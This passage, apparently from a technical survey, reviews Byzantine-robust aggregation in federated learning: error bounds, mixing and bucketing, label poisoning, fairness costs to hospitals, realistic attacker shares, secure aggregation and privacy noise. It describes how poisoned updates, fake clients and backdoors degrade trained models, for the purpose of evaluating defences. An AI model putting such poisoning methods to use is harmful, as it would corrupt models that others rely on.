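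The method works because any two sets of 16 clients out of 20 have at least 12 in common, so the mixed updates have most of their ingredients in common. A malicious update gets into an honest client's average only if it lies closer than some honest update that it displaces, which limits the damage it can do there. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that mixing turns a rule with robustness coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

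8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

With four attackers among 100 clients, the factor in front is 0.33. With mixing, the coefficients of Krum and the two medians shrink to zero as attackers become rare. Finding the neighbours takes on the order of n²d operations, about as many as Krum.

In the paper's MNIST tests with four malicious clients out of 17, each of the four rules had a worst accuracy between 36% and 43% with bucketing and at least 70% with mixing. Against the small-shift attack of Baruch's team, bucketing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 40%. Bucketing formed nine groups, and up to four could contain a malicious client, which left a bare honest majority. Against the copying attack, bucketing raised Krum's accuracy from 87% to 95%, and mixing raised it to 98%. On CIFAR-10, with only two malicious clients out of 17 and data that differed moderately between clients, the small-shift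 attack kept the accuracy of both medians with bucketing near 10%, which is no better than guessing.

### What no rule can recover

Both repairs reduce the harm, but neither can distinguish an honest client with unusual data from an attacker imitating one. This ambiguity makes a squared gradient of order (f/n)G² unavoidable, where G² bounds the variance of the honest clients' gradients. *ProDiGy* (2025) adds that malicious updates become harder to distinguish as the clients' data differ more.

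A fixed bound G² is often unrealistic. Suppose one client's gradient is θ and another's is always 0. Their variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity*, therefore let the variance grow with the honest mean gradient g:

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² over the honest clients ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

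In the example, g is θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. They proved that under this condition no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

When B is 0, the limit on the fraction of attackers is the familiar one half. When B is 1, it falls to one third, so 20 clients can tolerate six attackers instead of nine.

A simplified version of their proof shows why a majority of honest clients is no longer enough. Suppose 30 clients train one parameter. The best value is 0 for ten of them and a million for another ten. The remaining ten have no relevant data, so their gradient is always 0. The best value for the honest clients is a million if the clients at 0 are malicious, and 0 if the clients at a million are malicious. The server cannot distinguish these two cases, although two thirds of the clients are honest in both. Clients without relevant data don't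 help it do so, so attackers only need to be as numerous as the honest clients that have relevant data.

Below the limit, differences between honest clients still increase the unavoidable error, which is proportional to fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f). With four attackers among 20 clients (f = 4, n = 20), the factor multiplying G² is 0.33 when B² is 0, 0.5 when B² is 1, and 1 when B² is 2.

Allouah and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit, and between one and nine malicious clients that reversed their gradients. They combined mixing with each of four rules, Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, which would match the theory if B² were about 2. The experiment shows only that these four rules failed, but it explains why a rule that nominally tolerates up to half of the clients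 being malicious can fail at a much lower fraction.

The exception is a model with enough parameters to fit every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients then vanish at the same point, and G is 0. Karimireddy's team proved that training can reach the optimum in this case, provided the malicious share is small enough relative to 1/B². Honest clients increasingly agree as training proceeds, so a persistent attacker eventually stands out. The team expects most realistic models to fit honest clients' data perfectly, but a keyboard model cannot do so when two people follow the same phrase with different words.

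### When the plain average is the best choice

An attacker who can only falsify labels is weaker, and when clients differ greatly, the average may then be as good as any other rule. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers malicious clients that mislabel their examples but otherwise follow the protocol. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest mean, and ξ the largest distance between an honest gradient and that mean. Poisoned clients can shift the average by at most εA, where ε = f/n. A robust rule's error depends instead on ξ, because the rule may discard honest clients that far from the mean.

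For a standard linear classifier, Peng's team showed that A and ξ have the same order of magnitude when each honest client holds one class of examples and shares it with nobody. A mislabelled data set is then hardly stranger than an honest one. The squared gradient left after training has these orders of magnitude:

| Rule | Remaining squared gradient |
|---|---|
| Average | ε²ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | ε²ξ² / (1 − 2ε)² |
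| Centred clipping | εξ² |
| Lower limit for any rule that cannot identify the attackers | ε²ξ² |

The factor here is ε², whereas the earlier limit used ε, because ξ measures the most unusual client and G a typical one. The trimmed mean's bound is about 1.6 times the average's when 10% of clients are poisoned, and 25 times the average's when 40% are.

In the experiments, one of ten clients was poisoned. When each client held a single class, averaging did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the trimmed mean failed when the model was a neural network. No rule matched training without an attack, and presumably none could have, since only the poisoned client had examples of its class. With the linear model, averaging was clearly the worst when the clients had similar data, and two other defences did best when the data differed moderately.

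Peng and colleagues therefore give an operator a reason to keep the average only if malicious clients cannot alter their updates.

### Which clients bear the cost

Average accuracy can hide the loss to a particular client. Malkani (2026) measured this loss on real medical data in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, dividing patients by the hospital or region where they were treated. The table gives results for four hospitals predicting heart disease and six centres classifying skin lesions, with no attackers, equal weights for all clients and a server that guarded against one attacker. The second figure in each pair is for the worst-served hospital or centre. Krum cannot run on the heart disease data, which has only four clients.

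| Rule | Heart disease, overall / worst | Skin lesions, overall / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.9% / 66.6% | 49.6% / 43.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8% / 69.8% | 44.3% / 37.1% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% / 65.8% | 44.2% / 37.8% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4% / 70.7% | 49.4% / 43.5% |
| Krum | – | 23.2% / 17.7% |

The median helped the worst-served hospital in one task and hurt the worst-served centre in the other, so robust rules don't always harm a minority. The client that loses influence can be small or large. In the heart disease task, it was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 30 training patients. In the skin task, it was the largest centre, which held 53% of the images. Under the median, each had about half the influence that an equal share would have given it. Both clients' updates lay far from the rest.

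Weighting clients by their number of examples can make the problem worse. If one centre holds more than half of the images, a weighted median always equals that centre's update. Malkani found that in that case the other five centres would have lost at most 0.7 percentage points on their own patients by leaving the collaboration, compared with up to 42 points under other rules.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. When one hospital in the heart disease task shifted its updates by one standard deviation, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median and 0.3 under averaging. The models were all linear and there were at most six clients, so larger systems may behave differently.

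To give more weight to clients that the model serves badly, some operators have each client multiply its update by its own loss. Clients with poor predictions then send longer vectors, so a server that screens out long vectors removes the clients this scheme should help. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a screen on three image data sets and one of news articles, with ten honest and four malicious updates per round. The screen rejected 22% to 36% of the highest-loss fifth of honest updates, while catching only 61% to 69% of the malicious ones.

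In their own method, FUSE, the server computes a reference direction for each class from 20 trusted, labelled examples. It then removes updates that are far too long or that don't fit any mixture of these directions. FUSE rejected at most 10% of the high-loss honest updates overall and caught at least 86% of the malicious ones. But it rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates in its worst case, the small-shift attack on the news data.

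FUSE still needs a value for f, the assumed number of attackers, and a cautious guess can harm honest clients without changing overall accuracy much. Sun and colleagues kept the server's guess at four while reducing the real number of attackers from four to none. Accuracy on MNIST stayed about the same, but the server rejected honest clients in place of the missing attackers. The share of the honest clients' extra weighting that remained after screening fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.

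Using a trusted data set also requires assumptions. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to pull every update toward a trusted direction. FUSE's guarantees assume that clients differ only in how often each class occurs, so that a handwritten 7 looks much the same on every client. A client whose sevens look unlike the trusted examples may still count as an outlier.

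## How strong an attacker to assume

Most of the guarantees and attacks so far assume that malicious clients know every honest update and can send any vector, and that the server can inspect each update it receives. An operator also has to estimate f, and the choice of defence depends heavily on that estimate.

### Shares of malicious clients in experiments and in practice

Researchers usually test aggregation rules with between 20% and nearly 50% of clients malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that no attacker could reach such shares in a large deployment. Google's keyboard app had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. The table compares the usual experiments with the paper's estimates for systems that run on phones.

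| | Earlier experiments | Estimate for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50 to 100 | Thousands to billions |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Clients that falsify data | 20% to 50% | At most 0.1% |
| Clients that alter updates | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% |

The last two estimates differ because falsifying data requires only access to what a phone records, while altering an update requires breaking into the phone's operating system. An attacker could do that by buying phones at about $25 each and removing their protections. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes, and could probably earn more by using the same access to steal passwords. An insider at the company that makes the app might compromise more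 than 10% of the phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also limit what attackers know. Attackers who falsify data choose their examples once, before training starts, and never see the model during training. Attackers who alter updates see the shared model whenever the server selects one of their phones, but they know only the data on their own phones.

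These percentages are expert judgements drawn from surveys and from discussions at a Google workshop in 2020, not from counts of real attacks. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they knew one large deployment well and perhaps viewed it favourably.

### Averaging and simple defences when attackers are rare

In 2017, a reviewer of the Krum paper suspected that averaging would stay competitive at realistic failure rates. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients, and the server drew 25 or 50 of them in each round. The table shows accuracy under plain averaging on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase).

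| Data | No attack | 0.1% falsify data | 0.01% alter updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that averaging is highly robust in practice. For falsified data the table supports them, although another part of the paper puts the loss on FEMNIST at about 5 percentage points instead of 2. (It also gives about 2 points for altered updates, instead of the 10 shown here.)

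For altered updates, the conclusion depends on their choice to report the best accuracy the model reached in any round. Under averaging, a single altered update can destroy the model, and they note that it learns nothing more afterwards. In the FEMNIST test, the server drew 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 in all. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, it would draw a malicious client two or three times, typically for the first time after about 200 rounds. The 73.4% may therefore be the accuracy the model had before the attack began.

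The small number of clients per round also matters. With 50 clients, about one round in 200 includes a malicious one. Google's Japanese keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round. With the same share of malicious clients, nearly half of its 3,000 rounds would have included at least one, so averaging with no limit on the updates would not have been safe.

Norm bounding, a very simple limit, is enough to prevent this. The server shortens any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ and then averages. In the seven-number example, a τ of 1.5 reduces the two tens to 1.5 and gives an average of 1.23, compared with an honest mean of 1.12. One malicious phone among 6,500 can contribute at most τ/6,500 to the average. Norm bounding takes little longer to compute than a plain average.

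In the tests, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all lost at most one percentage point of accuracy at the shares of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. They also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients altering their updates, to see whether small shifts would add up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points. This fits the formula for perfectly hidden poison, which gives an unavoidable error in one parameter of 0.32σ when 20% of clients are malicious, but only about 0.001σ when 0.1% are.

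When attackers are this rare, the accuracy an aggregation rule loses without an attack matters more than its accuracy under the worst attack. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 honest clients, norm bounding and the trimmed mean matched averaging at 86.6% accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%.

### Backdoors, fake clients and small groups

The study covers only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack can succeed with far fewer clients. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight malicious participants out of 80,000 (0.01%) made their backdoor work half the time under averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that share as realistic.

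An attacker could gain a large share of clients more easily by registering fake ones, programs that imitate phones, than by breaking into real phones. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025), the conference version of the PoisonedFL paper, assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones, or a sixth of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients, arguing that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices before it deploys federated learning. This argument is reasonable for a phone maker, which can require each device to prove that it runs the genuine app, but weaker for a service that anyone can join with their own software.

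In a group of ten hospitals or banks, one malicious member is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates impractical in such groups, because the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. They found that falsified data had no effect even under averaging, but the attackers in that test were a small share of the institutions' customers, so honest data always outweighed false data.

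The argument from contracts also has little bearing on accidents, because a bank with a faulty data pipeline can send bad updates for months without anyone breaking an agreement. But a robust rule won't necessarily help. In Malkani's heart disease experiment, one attacking hospital did much more harm under the median than under averaging.

### When false data can do the work of false updates

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, attackers who only falsify data are no weaker than those who alter updates. This matters if attackers who only falsify data are the more common kind.

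The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each user i has a personal model θᵢ and all users share a global model ρ. Training minimises the sum of the users' losses plus a penalty for the distance between each personal model and the global one, such as λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖². As λ grows, the personal models merge with the global one, which gives ordinary federated learning.

Suppose each model has one parameter, and ten honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 0. With the squared penalty, ρ is the mean of the personal models. An attacker who wants ρ to be 1 could send false gradients until it gets there, or supply examples that fit a personal model of 11, because (10 × 0 + 11)/11 = 1. The second method needs enough examples to keep the penalty from pulling the attacker's model back toward the others.

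The general proof takes the same two steps. First, if the attacker's false gradients converge to a fixed vector, some false personal model produces nearly the same vector. Second, the attacker labels a large set of examples with that model, and honest training on those examples recovers it. An attacker using false data can therefore get arbitrarily close to any target model that false gradients can reach.

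The proof needs a convex loss, a constant learning rate and a false gradient that converges. It also assumes that any user who supplies enough data ends up with the personal model that the data describe, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the assumption about users' data holds for linear and logistic regression. It fails for deep neural networks because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions, so examples cannot determine the parameters uniquely. For these networks, the theorem covers only the last layer, with all earlier layers fixed.

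The equivalence also requires that the attacker can supply as much data as it likes. In linear regression, a single false example is enough, but its size grows in proportion to the number of users and its label grows with the square of that number, so a basic outlier test could find it. The attacker can use examples of ordinary size instead, but then the number needed grows with the square of the number of users, so 1,000 users might require on the order of a million examples. Capping each client's data removes this condition, which helps explain why Shejwalkar and colleagues found a cap so effective against false data.

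Other cases need far less data. On the MNIST digits, one attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 images each and tried to make the global model label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. About 2,000 false examples were enough with a squared-distance penalty. In a test with false gradients, the attack failed with a plain-distance penalty, which limits each user's influence on the global model as the geometric median does.

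The theorem does not depend on where the computation takes place, so a company that collects everybody's data and trains the same kind of model on one machine faces the same attack. Recommendation systems already work this way, and Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that people can easily create fake accounts on such platforms. Facebook reported removing around 6 billion in 2019.

For neural networks on one machine, the evidence is experimental. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests an attacker who sees the model's parameters before every step and adds images to each batch. The attacker chooses images whose gradients imitate a harmful gradient as closely as possible. The imitation is imperfect because a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the network has parameters. False images did less harm overall than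 false gradients, but poisoning as little as 1% of the examples could still reduce the network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* cites both results as evidence that robust aggregation matters beyond distributed training. That is true in the worst case, but someone who plants false pages on the web does not see the parameters of the model that will learn from them, let alone before every training step. An operator who trains on one machine can also read the training examples, which a federated server cannot.

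### When the server sees only the sum

In the usual protocol for secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The random vectors cancel in the total. If the seven clients in the example used this protocol, the server would learn only that their updates add up to 25.6. Seven honest clients that each sent about 3.66 would produce the same total, so the server could not tell that anything was wrong. Even norm bounding requires the server to know each update's length or have proof that it is short enough.

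*ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) reconciles privacy with robustness for rules that use only distances between updates, such as Krum. Each client splits its update into K pieces and publishes a short cryptographic commitment, which prevents it from changing the values later. It then sends every other client a coded share of the pieces. Colluding clients, up to a chosen number, cannot recover an update from its shares, but clients can still compute with the shares. From their results, the server recovers the distance between every pair of updates, uses these distances to choose which clients to keep, and obtains only the sum of those clients' updates.

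When K is greater than 1, each client sends about

(2n/K)d + 3n(n − 1)/2

numbers per round, compared with d in ordinary federated learning. Suppose there are 100 clients and a million parameters, and the system must withstand ten malicious clients, ten colluding ones and ten that drop out. The largest permitted K is then 25, and each client sends about 8 million numbers. BREA, an earlier scheme, would require about 100 million.

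The second term makes the scheme unsuitable for very large rounds. With 6,500 phones, that term alone is 63 million numbers per phone. The server also learns all the distances between updates, which is more than it would learn from a sum. The scheme does not stop poisoned updates that Krum would accept.

Other designs have their own drawbacks. A server can divide clients into random groups, learn only the sum of each group's updates, and compare the sums. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues observe that small groups give less privacy, while large ones make a malicious update easier to hide. The ELSA system splits the work between two servers in separate trust domains.

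### Noise added for privacy

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the finished model can still reveal information about its training examples. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that adding or removing one example hardly changes the probability of any result. Each client adds random noise to its gradient before sending it, to protect its examples from the server as well.

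Robust aggregation rules depend on honest updates being close together, and noise in the updates drives them apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of a million entries has a length of about 10. Averaging many clients' updates cancels most of the noise, but Krum outputs a single client's update with all its noise.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) that adding privacy noise invalidates the usual method of establishing the 2017 guarantee. That method requires the gradient to be sufficiently larger than the noise. Near a minimum, the gradient approaches zero while the privacy noise stays the same, so no aggregation rule can meet the requirement, however weak the privacy.

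They therefore relaxed the requirement to apply only where the gradient is longer than some length η, and proved that training brings the squared length of the gradient down to about η². The smallest η² this allows grows in proportion to d, and shrinks with larger batches, more data or weaker privacy. In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, carefully chosen settings, such as larger batches, gave reasonable accuracy with both protections. The problem comes partly from how resilience is defined, and the paper opens with a note that refers readers to a later analysis with a more general definition.

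A small simulation in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) shows how large the loss can be. Five of 20 clients sent reversed updates. Accuracy with the trimmed mean was 76.7% without privacy noise and 65.1% with it, slightly below the 67.7% of the undefended average. About 70% of the examples belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have been more accurate than either the trimmed mean with noise or the undefended average. The simulation used synthetic data and a single configuration, so the figures illustrate the conflict but don't show how large it is in real systems.

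### Many rules against many attacks

Papers that propose a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a common benchmark, FLPoison, with 15 attacks and 17 defences, and ran it under several training algorithms and degrees of heterogeneity. They found that crude early attacks, such as random noise and reversed gradients, do little harm against Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, but do noticeable harm against simpler outlier detection such as Auror. Attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates are harder to detect.

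Their survey of the attacks also shows a bias in the older experiments. It describes eight attacks on updates, of which seven were designed for clients that send a single gradient and only one, by Minghong Fang's team, for clients that take many local steps as in federated averaging. This makes it less surprising that FedReview found that some well-known attacks had little effect in realistic training.

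*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) argues that we don't, because newer rules either fail against newer attacks or need a clean data set on the server. Its method, FoundationFL, keeps the median or the trimmed mean but adds artificial updates to those from the clients. The server records the largest and smallest value of every parameter and finds the client update furthest from both extremes. It adds several copies of that update to make the collection more uniform, then applies the median or trimmed mean. The paper reports that FoundationFL clearly outperformed existing robust rules in tests on six data sets with 12 attacks.

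FoundationFL is itself a new aggregation rule in the ordinary sense, since it combines n updates into one vector in a new way. It can do worse than the rule it builds on. In the seven-number example, the extremes are 0.8 and 10, and the update furthest from both is 1.5. Adding three copies of 1.5 raises the median from 1.2 to 1.5. If the two attackers sent 50 and 100 instead, the server would copy the 50, and four copies would make the median 50. Blanchard and colleagues had found the same weakness in a rule that chooses the most central update.

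Fang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the artificial updates because the server is secure. But they also assume that attackers know the aggregation rule and every client's update, which is enough to calculate the artificial updates.

Other comparisons support the narrower point that newer rules are not reliably better. In the XFED tests, the older rules lost much less accuracy than the newer FLAME and SignGuard. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that when 10% of clients were malicious, even norm bounding did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST.

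### Official guidance and real deployments

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning lists robust aggregation among the defences against update poisoning, but warns that determined attackers can design updates to evade it. It adds that clipping updates and adding privacy noise help only to some extent and usually reduce accuracy.

Software for robust aggregation is easy to obtain. The Flower library includes Multi-Krum, and *ByzFL* (2025) describes a research library that combines such rules with bucketing or nearest neighbour mixing and tests them against standard attacks. Neither library is evidence that anyone uses robust aggregation to train a product. *Byzantine Machine Learning* states that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, but it cites only research papers for this.

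Shejwalkar and colleagues made the most direct statement about use in practice in 2021, writing that real applications implemented only averaging. They cited Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri, the Chinese bank WeBank's credit-scoring system, and IBM's federated learning software. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues named the first three as examples of federated learning in use but did not connect any of them to a robust rule.

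For at least some of its models, Google has since changed what phones upload. In the newest system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones send encrypted examples instead of updates, so the limits on what false data can do matter more than the tolerance of Krum or the median. Peng and colleagues had found that the plain average may be the best rule when attackers can only mislabel their examples and clients differ greatly.
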